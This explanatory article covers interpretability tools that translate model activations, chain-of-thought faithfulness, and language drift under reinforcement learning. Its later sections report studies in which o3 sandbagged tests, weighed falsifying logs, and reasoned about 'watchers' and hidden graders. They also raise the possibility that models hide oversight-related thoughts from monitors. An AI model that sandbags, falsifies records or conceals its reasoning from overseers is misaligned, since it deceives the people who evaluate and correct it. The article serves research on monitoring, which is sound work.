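# Reading the internal states of AI systems: how machine representations are translated into words, and how the translations mislead

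## What does it mean to read a machine's internal state?

Reading an AI system's internal state means describing in ordinary words what the system is computing at a given moment. The systems studied are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and continue it. Between input and output, such a model computes with numbers, and many recent models also write long working notes before they answer. Developers and auditors want to understand both the numbers and the notes, because a final answer rarely shows how the model reached it. Researchers have built several tools that translate the numbers into sentences, but those sentences can be wrong, and so can a model's own account of its work.

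### One sentence through a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, processed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin".

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can include information from the vector at "Dallas". A second component then processes each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token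 in its vocabulary and selects one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

The word "Texas" appears nowhere in the prompt or the answer. A person would need it as an intermediate step, but a model might have memorised the completion. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept a person can name. In this copy, they found that features for Texas linked "Dallas" to "Austin". In the original model, they then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento". The Texas step was therefore present in the activations and affected the answer, although a more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

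This kind of reading is slow and partial. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that their diagrams simplify even what the approximate copy does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

A reasoning model writes notes before it answers. Given the same question, it might first write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". These notes are called the model's chain of thought. Each token goes back into the model as input, so the notes can serve as working memory, and anyone can read the Texas step. But the model still computes every word of the notes through activations, and the notes may not match that computation.

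### How training shapes what a model writes

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, and two of their methods matter here.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair inputs with the outputs they want and adjust the model to make those outputs more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their form. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, used this method to make a reasoning model write its notes in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "Texas" becomes "Grknf". They collected the model's own responses to ordinary prompts, encoded the notes, left the answers in English, and trained the model on about 85,500 of the resulting examples.

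In reinforcement learning, the model has no example answers to copy. It makes attempts, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more probable. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final answer, so an answer to a mathematics problem might earn 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as rewarding whichever chains of thought lead to correct answers. The reward does not directly depend on what the chain of thought says, so it may be clear, cryptic or irrelevant as long as the answer is correct.

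Developers often add a penalty during training for moving too far from the starting model. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For each possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. Suppose that at some point in its notes the original model writes "check" with probability 0.9 and "vantage" with probability 0.1. If training leaves these unchanged, the divergence is zero. If it moves them to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04, and at 0.5 and 0.5 it is about 0.51. Because the penalty rises steeply as the wording departs from the original, the model shifts to an odd word only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

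In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty when training a language model to describe activations. Their reward did not require readable descriptions, but the penalty and a suitable starting point were enough to keep the descriptions in plain English. However, a KL penalty only keeps the wording close to that of an earlier model and does not test whether the descriptions are accurate.

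### Vectors and unfamiliar text

An operator, the person or company responsible for running a model, may encounter two different kinds of material. One is the activation, a list of raw numbers that nobody could mistake for English or read without a tool.

A chain of thought looks like ordinary language, so readers may not notice when reading it that way misleads them. Sometimes the problem is obvious, as when reasoning models use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point to an OpenAI report on misbehaving AI agents that printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' notes, presumably because the notes were hard to follow.

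Two sentences in a model's notes can also look much alike to a reader but affect the final answer very differently. Du and colleagues examined a model's notes on a geometry problem. In one sentence the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and in another that its error might lie in the coordinates of point A. The researchers restarted the model many times from each point in the notes and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The first sentence made no difference, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised the chance of the correct answer from about 52% to about 94%.

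### From the state to the reader

In every reading of an activation, someone takes an internal state, a tool translates it into text, and a person interprets the text. Reading a chain of thought takes fewer steps because the model writes the text itself, unless a second model then paraphrases it. Each step can lose or add meaning.

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's database and is about to delete a table of old orders. Suppose also that we know the agent's full internal state, which nobody could in practice. According to that state, the table looks like a duplicate and a backup probably exists, though the agent has not checked for one.

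The operator first has to choose which activation to translate, and she picks the one at the token just before the delete command. The model represented its doubt about the backup several tokens earlier, and little of that doubt survives there, so the tool receives "backup" and "delete" without the "probably". Real tools also lose information at this stage. The approximate copy of the model that Lindsey and colleagues used does not fully reproduce the original's activations, and they had no way to interpret the part it missed.

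The tool then writes: "The agent is deleting the old orders table, which has a full backup from Sunday night." Nothing in the state concerned Sunday night. The tool added a detail that usually accompanies backups. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar errors in their own tool's output. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the output might state that the passage names a particular king when the passage names none.

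Finally, the operator reads the sentence as she would read a message from a colleague. A colleague who mentions Sunday night's backup has normally checked that it is there, so she concludes that the agent checked too, although the sentence doesn't include that claim, and she lets the deletion go ahead. People are poor at interpreting a model's notes even when they read them directly, without a tool to translate. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people to identify which steps in a model's notes had influenced later ones. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time.

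### Legible, faithful and true

The operator's mistake was to treat a clear sentence as an accurate one. Three properties need to be kept apart.

A report is legible if a person can read it without further aid. Davies and Bearman propose rating chains of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). The rating covers only readability, so a misleading chain can score a 4. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some researchers call a text legible if a human can follow it, while others measure legibility by how well a weaker model can use the text to catch bad responses.

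A report is faithful if it matches the computation that the model performed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with distinguishing explanations that satisfy people from explanations that reflect a model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful report to give a complete and correct causal account of how the model got its output. Others think this standard is too strict. Any explanation in words compresses what it explains, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a report that leaves out an influential factor can be incomplete without being unfaithful. That objection is fair, but such a report is still of little use to an operator who needed to know about the missing factor.

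A report is true if what it says about the world is correct, but a false report can still be faithful to the model's computation. If a model has wrongly learned that Houston is the capital of Texas, writes "the capital of Texas is Houston" and answers accordingly, that statement may describe its computation perfectly.

A model's explanation of how it did a sum can be legible but unfaithful. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two computations running in parallel, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method does give the right answer, but the model had not used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic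 without such a guide.

The cipher model that Fang and Marks trained is a plausible case of the reverse, a report that is faithful but illegible. The model writes its notes in ROT-13, so they look like gibberish to anyone who does not know the cipher. Fang and Marks asked it questions such as the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. Its decoded notes usually contained the right intermediate steps, naming the correct person 73.5% of the time and the correct state 83.7% of the time. The activations also matched the notes. When the researchers converted activations from the later-middle layers directly into vocabulary tokens, they often got the English word the model was spelling in cipher. This does not prove that the notes are faithful, because Fang and Marks did not test whether the answers depended on them. Their training method may also have left the original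 model's English-based activations largely in place, which would make this cipher easier to decode than one a model developed on its own.

Legibility and faithfulness tend to rise together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training aimed at faithfulness raised legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, and training aimed only at correct answers lowered them by 2.1. These are small average differences based on a language model's grading, and they can't show whether any single report is faithful.

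Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to check. A reader can judge whether a description is legible by reading it, and can look up a fact such as the capital of Texas, but nobody has an independent record of what a model computed. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* calls an unlikely description of an activation "implausible" rather than false.

### What an operator might decide

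Some important decisions rest on these reports, including whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used translated activations in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The translations suggested that the models suspected they were being tested more often than their written text showed. If the translations are right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and a developer has grounds to delay the release or build a more realistic test. A developer who relies on a wrong translation would discount a sound test result.

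Another decision is whether to stop a run in progress. Davies and Bearman recount that after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity had it been running. Such monitoring becomes less effective as chains of thought become less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the chains of thought from its new model, GPT-6 Astra, were substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, but it released the model anyway.

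Engineers can also use a reading just to decide where to look for a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Translations of its activations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They could confirm the fault by looking at the data, even if the translations had misdescribed the model's computation. When a translation suggests that a model suspects it is being tested but hasn't said so, there is no comparable data to inspect, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check those readings against any ground truth.

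## Why do trained systems drift away from ordinary language?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to use words in their ordinary sense, because a private code can be as useful as English. The result is language drift, in which the model's language moves away from human usage. Sometimes the drift is visible because the model repeats words or makes grammatical errors. In other cases, the text reads normally but the words have changed meaning.

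### How two agents could swap "left" and "right"

Suppose a prize lies in one of two boxes. One agent, the speaker, can see which box holds it and sends a single word, "left" or "right", to a second agent, the listener. The listener then opens a box. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the prize is inside and 0 otherwise.

If both agents use the words in their ordinary sense, they earn 1 every time. They also earn 1 every time if both reverse the words, so that "left" means the right-hand box and "right" means the left-hand box. The reward depends only on which box the listener opens, so the agents lose reward only if their codes differ. Someone who read the reversed pair's messages as English would look in the wrong box every time, even though the agents had a perfect score.

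The number of equally good codes grows quickly with the number of boxes and words. Ten boxes and ten words can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, one of which is ordinary English, and the agents earn full reward with any pairing they both use.

The two codes earn equal rewards, but a pair that starts with English also needs a way to reach the reversed code without losing reward along the way. If the speaker alone begins to reverse the words, the reward drops and training corrects the change. A spare word lets the pair avoid that drop. Suppose the speaker has never used the word "up", and the listener happens to open the left-hand box on receiving it. The speaker can then replace "left" with "up" without changing the reward. Once "left" is out of use, the listener's response to it no longer affects the reward and can change to opening the right-hand box. The speaker can then use "left" for the right-hand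 box, which leaves "right" unused. The listener's response to "right" can now change to opening the left-hand box, and the speaker can replace "up" with "right" to complete the swap. Training does not favour the swap, but random changes can produce it because no step lowers the reward.

A model that writes a chain of thought is both writer and reader, because it later takes its own words as input. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophy paper, gives a human parallel. Kate sometimes takes a pill during the night and can't remember in the morning whether she did, so she tips the bottle over after taking it. She could equally well have chosen the opposite code, where an upright bottle means she took the pill. A visitor who saw the bottle on its side would probably think she had knocked it over.

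### Codes that earlier systems developed

The philosopher David Lewis described situations like these as signalling games in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees the state of the world, a receiver acts on the sender's signal, and both benefit if the act fits the state. For Lewis, the signal's meaning is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives driving on the right as a standard example of a convention, since driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports that small groups playing the game quickly developed shared signals, though less often when there were more than two states or when some states were more likely than others.

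*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) showed that software agents could invent a language without human examples. The agents moved around a simulated plane with landmarks. Each had a private goal, which might require another agent to go somewhere, and all shared one reward. They could communicate with up to 20 symbols, which had no meaning at the start. Training produced separate symbols for landmarks, actions and agents, which the agents combined into short messages. They usually sent the symbol for "go" first, because the listener could start moving before it received the destination. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it.

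In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook trained agents to negotiate in English over how to divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for good deals, and when the researchers updated both agents together, their language moved away from human usage.

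The fact-checking site Snopes reproduces a sample exchange between two agents, Bob and Alice. Bob wrote "I can can I I everything else". Alice answered "Balls have zero to me" and then repeated "to me" several times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". He suggested that repetition could serve as a count, so that writing "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. Snopes concluded that the code was easy to decipher, but Batra's example was only an illustration and does not establish what Alice's repetitions meant. That would require finding out what each message led the other agent to expect.

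The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they froze one agent as an imitator of human negotiators and trained only the other, with one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. Many journalists reported this change to the training as an emergency shutdown. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) quotes The Sun asking "Are machines taking over?" and the Australian channel Seven News announcing an "artificial intelligence emergency". Mike Lewis, the Facebook paper's lead author, told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running.

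*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) measured how drift affects human readers. In its game, a speaker agent describes one of two pictures and a listener agent has to pick it out. When the agents invented a code from scratch, the listener was right 98% of the time on the harder pairs of pictures. People who read the same messages were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

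The researchers then took a speaker that had learned to write English captions and trained it on the game's reward. People had understood its captions 78% of the time before this training, but only 62% of the time after it, while the trained listener was right 82% of the time. Adding a KL penalty raised people's accuracy to 69%, recovering less than half of the loss, and lowered the listener's to 79%.

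Some of the drift was easy to see, as when one speaker wrote "it is camping camping" and another used "tree" to mean the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified pragmatic drift, in which a person and the trained listener interpret the same message differently. To isolate it, they restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and accurate. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the listener was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When training also adjusted how both agents processed the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

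In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", although Mike had a hat in both pictures. People could only guess which picture was meant, but the listener picked the correct one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the caption had come to carry extra information, perhaps that the hat was yellow. An operator reading the caption would see a clear, true English sentence and no sign that the listener was getting extra information from it.

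### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only reinforcement learning and no worked examples to imitate. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the model earned rewards for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between the required tags, regardless of what it wrote there. It became much better at solving problems, but its notes were hard to read and mixed languages, particularly English and Chinese.

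For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for language consistency. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of this reward on a smaller model. Consistency declined during training without the reward but remained stable with it, and the model trained with it did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another small model whose language consistency fell to zero when only accuracy was rewarded. Adding a consistency term to the reward fixed this without reducing accuracy. Where researchers have measured the effect, keeping a model to one language has reduced its performance little or not at all.

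Language mixing is a mild form of drift. Bilingual people do it too, and a reader who knows both languages can often follow. The language a model drifts towards also depends on its training. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that reinforcement learning moved models' reasoning back towards the language that dominated their original training text.

### What training permits

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turned the informal argument about rewards into three theorems. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, is here another name for outcome-based reinforcement learning. They define drift as the distance between a model and human language. For a prompt x, let P(z, y | x) be the probability that human language gives to notes z followed by answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the model's probability for the same text. The language drift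 of the model is then an expected KL divergence:

LD(π) = the average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [ P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ]

The sum runs over all possible notes and answers. Nobody can calculate P, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown.

This definition of drift weights its average by the human probabilities, while the KL penalty in training uses the new model's. In the earlier example, the human probabilities were 0.9 for "check" and 0.1 for "vantage". If a model writes each half the time, the drift is about 0.37. If its probability for "check" falls to 0.01, the drift is about 3.8, and if it never writes "check", the drift is infinite. With the penalty's weighting, the divergence could not exceed 2.3. The definition therefore mainly measures the loss of human wording that the model has stopped using. A model that wrote only one ordinary solution to each problem,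 and never the alternatives, would also have infinite drift.

Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift (Theorem 1). They assume a finite vocabulary and texts of limited length. They also assume that every possible text has nonzero probability under human language, the training data and every model, and that for every prompt the data favour some answers over others. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A training run can be any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls.

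The proof pairs each prompt with the notes that people are least likely to write and the answer that the training data favour most. A model that always produced this pair would earn the highest possible reward, however bizarre its notes. The proof then blends this model with the starting model, giving the bizarre model more and more weight, say 50%, then 90%, then 99%. The expected reward never falls, so the sequence counts as a training run. The probability of all other notes approaches zero, and the drift grows without limit.

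By Theorem 2, supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below a finite limit. The training examples now include notes as well as answers, and a run is any sequence of models whose cross-entropy on the examples never rises. Cross-entropy is lower when a model gives the examples higher probability. The proof splits drift into two parts. The first is the distance from human language to the examples, which is fixed. The second depends on how far the model is from the examples, and it stays below a limit set by the starting model because cross-entropy never rises. Both parts are finite because every text has a nonzero probability.

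That limit can still be very high, because the examples may themselves be unreadable, as they were for Fang and Marks's cipher model.

Theorem 1 also leaves out the KL penalty. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on training methods, proves that training with such a penalty amounts to matching one fixed distribution. In that distribution, any two sets of notes that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, so a bizarre code gains nothing over plain wording that earns the same reward. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the penalty has strength β, the best penalised model therefore exceeds the starting model's drift by at most 1/β. This limit is loose when the penalty is weak, and some developers use no penalty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, for example, set its penalty to zero.

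### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

A training method that permits drift may not produce any. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. If a model can already solve a task, training only has to bring out that ability, and its language can stay much as it was. They expect drift when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems, since its writing may then change too.

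They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, three small models that had learned only to predict text. They trained each model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems, five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning. Qwen was already familiar with this kind of problem. Before training, it gave the right answer 61% of the time, counting either its first or its last attempt, but it tended to keep going and invent more questions. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% by the same measure and had to learn much more.

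To estimate drift, Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the notes. They cut each set of notes off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-trained models saw the partial notes without the question and guessed the writer's answer. The legibility gap in the table is the area between the legibility curves for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, using each model's best checkpoints. A negative gap means that the notes from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

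| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Correct after supervised fine-tuning | Legibility gap, outside readers | Legibility gap, sibling runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Reinforcement learning made the notes harder to follow for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. Differences in accuracy do not explain the pattern, because it remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. In that comparison, the gaps were −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and 0.01 for Qwen.

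These results fit the hypothesis but cannot establish it. Only one of the three models, Qwen, was familiar with the task, and it is also larger than the other two and comes from a different developer. The readers were small language models, so the scores may not match what people would understand. How well a reader guesses from partial notes also depends on how early the writer gives the useful numbers, which has little to do with whether the words have kept their meanings. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used a single dataset and that their models' notes are much more readable than the strangest text from frontier reasoning models.

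Sullivan and Koller also tested whether separate runs drift in the same direction. They had each run's writing read by the other four runs of the same model with the same training method. Among the Llama and Gemma runs, those trained with reinforcement learning understood one another less well than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that each run developed its own way of writing. If so, a developer could not count on a second model from the same training programme to read the first one's notes.

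Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the supervised runs all imitated the same written solutions. The gaps were also smaller with sibling readers than with outside readers, possibly because sibling runs share some of their drift. But the two groups of readers differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

### Does limiting drift limit performance?

Theorem 3 is the most worrying of the three for anyone who hopes to keep models' notes readable, because it shows that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. It uses the same assumptions as Theorem 1. The important one is that human language gives every possible answer some probability, including wrong ones.

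A perfect model always gives the answer that the training data favour. People sometimes give other answers, so the perfect model's drift from ordinary language is infinite. The best model within a finite drift limit is therefore imperfect, and blending in a little of the perfect model raises its reward. The blend must exceed the limit, because the original model was already the best within it.

This proof holds even if the notes don't change. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the notes they would write. If the model is also right 90% of the time, its drift is zero. With the same notes, the drift is about 0.14 at 99% accuracy, about 0.37 at 99.9%, and infinite only at 100%. The theorem also doesn't establish how much reward a model would lose under a particular limit on drift. A model might reach a satisfactory score on a given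 task with almost no drift.

Sullivan and Koller accept that only the model's answers may change, but they argue that this is still drift. When people struggle with a problem, the notes they write mostly lead to wrong answers. If a model kept writing such notes but answered correctly, it would be drawing correct conclusions after faulty reasoning, so the notes could no longer mean what they mean to us.

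In a small example, one of their Llama models, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote notes whose meaning had shifted. In the problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, with a 30% discount for new customers, and the question is how much the grooming costs. The model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", worked out the $30 discount, gave $70 as the total cost of the dog, and then correctly answered that the grooming costs $70. The problem never gives a price for the dog, so "the cost of the dog" has to mean the price of grooming it. In another problem, the same kind of model wrote that three cities had 240 sheep in total, but that figure covered only two of them. The model then added the third city's 20 sheep to reach the right answer.

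A model might also write odd notes and still answer correctly because it has stopped using its notes. The researchers found evidence against this. When they replaced a model's notes with notes from another problem, the average probability of its original answer fell in every run. The dog and sheep examples could still be clumsy writing by a very small model. To show that "the cost of the dog" had acquired a new meaning, we would need to see the model use such phrases consistently, but Sullivan and Koller describe their examples as anecdotal.

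The examples also do not show that the drift was necessary for better performance. The Llama model that learned from written solutions solved the grooming problem in plain words, and the supervised Llama runs were more accurate overall, at 32% against 23%. But these runs had human solutions to copy. Such solutions are scarce for problems at the frontier, and developers rely more on reinforcement learning there.

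Even there, higher reward does not necessarily make the notes less readable. Suppose a model found a correct solution that people almost never find and explained it in clear English. The model would have drifted far by Sullivan and Koller's definition, because people would rarely have written that text. The definition does not separate new ideas from new language, so Theorem 3 cannot prove their stronger suggestion that developers must give up performance to keep reasoning open to monitoring. They have not yet tested that trade-off experimentally.

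## What do the strange words in reasoning models' notes mean?

Some reasoning models use familiar English words in ways that no English speaker would. The best-known examples come from o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its notes contain words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "watchers" where they don't seem to belong. Researchers disagree about whether these words have private meanings, abbreviate longer thoughts, help the model compute without meaning anything, or are accidents of training. Probably no single explanation covers them all. "Watchers" usually refers to someone or something checking the model's work, but long runs of "disclaim" and "illusions" may not refer to anything.

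### Samples from o3 and GPT-5

Many of the published samples come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Some of the study's tests gave the model a reason to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, reproduces several of the resulting notes.

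In one of them, o3 considers giving poor predictions and writes "we also want to appear plausible to watchers". A person can understand this, though "watchers" is an unusual word choice. In another, the model writes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats similar words more than ten times.

A single set of notes can move between clear and unreadable text. In one sandbagging test, o3 had answered questions wrongly on purpose and was deciding whether to admit it. It wrote that outsiders "can't see internal reasoning" and then started repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim". It then wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", before reasoning in fairly plain English that it had withheld its ability and that this was sandbagging.

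GPT-5, which OpenAI released later in 2025, shares some of this vocabulary. In notes published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it wrote "Now overshadow" and "But the illusions of", followed by stray quotation marks where a word should be. Its notes also contained rows of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's post found that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots, so the number is unlikely to be a count of anything.

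The words also turn up in ordinary problem-solving. On a chemistry question, o3 wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted" between steps about the shape of a molecule. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the same question in normal English.

### How common the words are

OpenAI and Apollo Research compared how often words appear in o3's notes with how often they appear in general web text. According to 1a3orn, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's notes on science questions as in ordinary text. The word was 6,943 times as common in its notes on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. "Overshadow" was about 60,000 times as common as usual on science questions.

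These ratios are so large partly because the words are rare to begin with. If "marinade" made up one in every million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 would mean that o3 used it about once every 120 words.

A high count also does not mean that the model chose the word separately each time. A LessWrong user searched o3's notes from one sandbagging test and found "marinade" 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". The user took this as evidence that the words were more than padding, since padding would not need a fixed order. But a habit can also produce a fixed phrase. Because the surrounding words vary so little, a reader can infer almost nothing about what "marinade" contributes.

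Counting can also miss drift when a fairly common word takes on a new meaning, because it picks out rare words that a model uses too often.

### Words that changed during training

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya found such words while studying versions of o3 for *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog. These versions were saved during reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable, before any safety training. The researchers were looking for "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a scenario.

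In one scenario, a model has recorded values above a permitted threshold and faces pressure to falsify the log. The late-training version of o3 considered in its notes whether a language model would score its answer for believability. In another scenario, the model answers a survey privately and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It considered changing them, but wrote that "some 'hidden evaluation'" might compare the two versions. In a third, the model must not use code for its calculations. It wrote that someone might catch it because "They can inspect vantage of conversation", where "vantage" seems to mean a view or record.

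Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five scenarios. The model rarely used them early in this training. It used them more often later, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as a grader or monitor. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to notice.

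According to Sullivan and Koller's theorems, outcome-based reinforcement learning can change how a model uses words, and here a large commercial model's usage did change. It is less clear how much the words' meanings changed, because the model was also thinking about oversight more. On alignment tests, the share of notes in which it said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A person who began to worry about being observed would also say "watchers" more often, without giving the word a new meaning. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" are better candidates for a change in meaning, since neither is an obvious English word for a hidden grader. Longer notes do not explain the increase in metagaming, which rose steadily in the log scenario while the notes stayed about the same length.

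GPT-5's use of "Redwood" shows how a reader can misinterpret a word that looks clear. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to organisations such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, it used the word more often than "OpenAI". If "Redwood" has become a general term for a safety test, GPT-5 was not mistaken about who ran the evaluation, and METR misread a general term as a name. Schoen and Nitishinskaya leave open which interpretation is right.

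An operator could search notes for words like these, but the absence of such words would not show that the model had stopped thinking about oversight. In the log scenario, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of samples late in capability training and in 2.7% of samples from the released o3. Falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. In one of the sandbagging tests, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period.

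### Possible explanations

1a3orn lists six possible causes of the strange words and expects several to operate together. The causes have different consequences for a reader, and researchers can tell some apart by deleting or replacing the words.

A word may have acquired a stable private meaning. 1a3orn describes how a model could start by using a few words, such as "watchers", in a slightly unusual sense, then do the same with more words until it had a new language. If the new language made the model's reasoning more effective, deleting the words should badly damage its performance. Word frequencies should also roughly follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as they do in human languages. Under this law, the frequency of the word ranked r is proportional to 1/(r + b)^a, where a and b are constants, so a few words are very common and most are rare. 1a3orn thinks the law follows from very general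 principles, so a match would be weak evidence by itself. A private meaning could also arise by random drift, without making the model better at its tasks. In that case, a penalty for unusual language should not reduce performance.

The notes may instead be shorthand. A participant in a 2026 LessWrong discussion compared o3's notes from before safety training to notes someone types on a phone in a personal style that nobody else can read. If so, the notes express ordinary thoughts, and writing them out in full should preserve the reasoning.

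The same discussion followed a post by the typology's author about DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalised long notes. When given puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each abbreviation takes two tokens and the full word takes one, so the abbreviations lengthened the notes even though they look like compression. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens and would have taken 89 with the animal names written out. The model also sometimes wrote a wrong Chinese character that sounded the same as the right one, a common slip for people who type Chinese phonetically. The post concludes that the model was imitating people's hurried notes. That explains "Dg" well, but it doesn't explain o3's vocabulary, because people do not write "vantage illusions parted" in hurried notes.

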